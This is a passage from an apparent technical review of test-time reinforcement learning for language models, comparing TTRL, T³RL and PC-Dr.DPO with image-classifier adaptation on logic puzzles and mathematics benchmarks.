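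The difference was largest on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. The verifier translated each solution into logical constraints for Z3, a program that tests whether constraints are consistent. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%.

A weak verifier can make results worse. With a half-billion-parameter verifier, T³RL averaged 14.3% over three mathematics benchmarks, below TTRL's 15.7%. The verifier often copied the answer from the response and printed it without calculating anything, so the check just confirmed the model's own answer. Even a verifier three times as large judged only about 73% of responses correctly. This may be why giving verified responses extra votes worked better than discarding all the others.

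### What carries over from image models

In both image classifiers and language models, wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves and outputs become less diverse. An image classifier that gives every image in a balanced stream the same label must mislabel the images from every other class. But a language model may be right to give the same answer every time it sees one mathematics problem, so unanimous responses are not by themselves a sign of collapse.

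The stream also differs, since a camera rarely receives exactly the same image twice, whereas Wang and colleagues went through the 30 AIME problems 240 times and MATH-500 40 times. The problems did not change, so changing conditions cannot explain the failures. Repetition can strengthen a wrong majority over many passes, but it also lets a method keep a history for each problem, as the cache and the flip rate do.

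Training on wrong answers can improve performance on other problems. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL on AIME 2024 alone, where most of the initial majority answers were probably wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 32.7% to 65.5%. This resembles the experiment in which Tent improved an image classifier using only images that the source model had misclassified. The new accuracy is close to the 65.0% that majority voting achieved without training, so the model may mainly have learned to give its most common answer more consistently.

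The language-model methods rely less on the original weights than the image methods. PC-Dr.DPO measures each change against the model from the previous step. Like CMF's moving anchor, this restrains single updates without limiting the total drift. None of the four language-model studies includes a method that periodically resets to the original weights in its main comparisons. In the 40% against 35% example, such a reset would restore the right answer's roughly 30% chance of winning the next vote, but the wrong answer would still be more likely to win because the original model gives it a higher probability.
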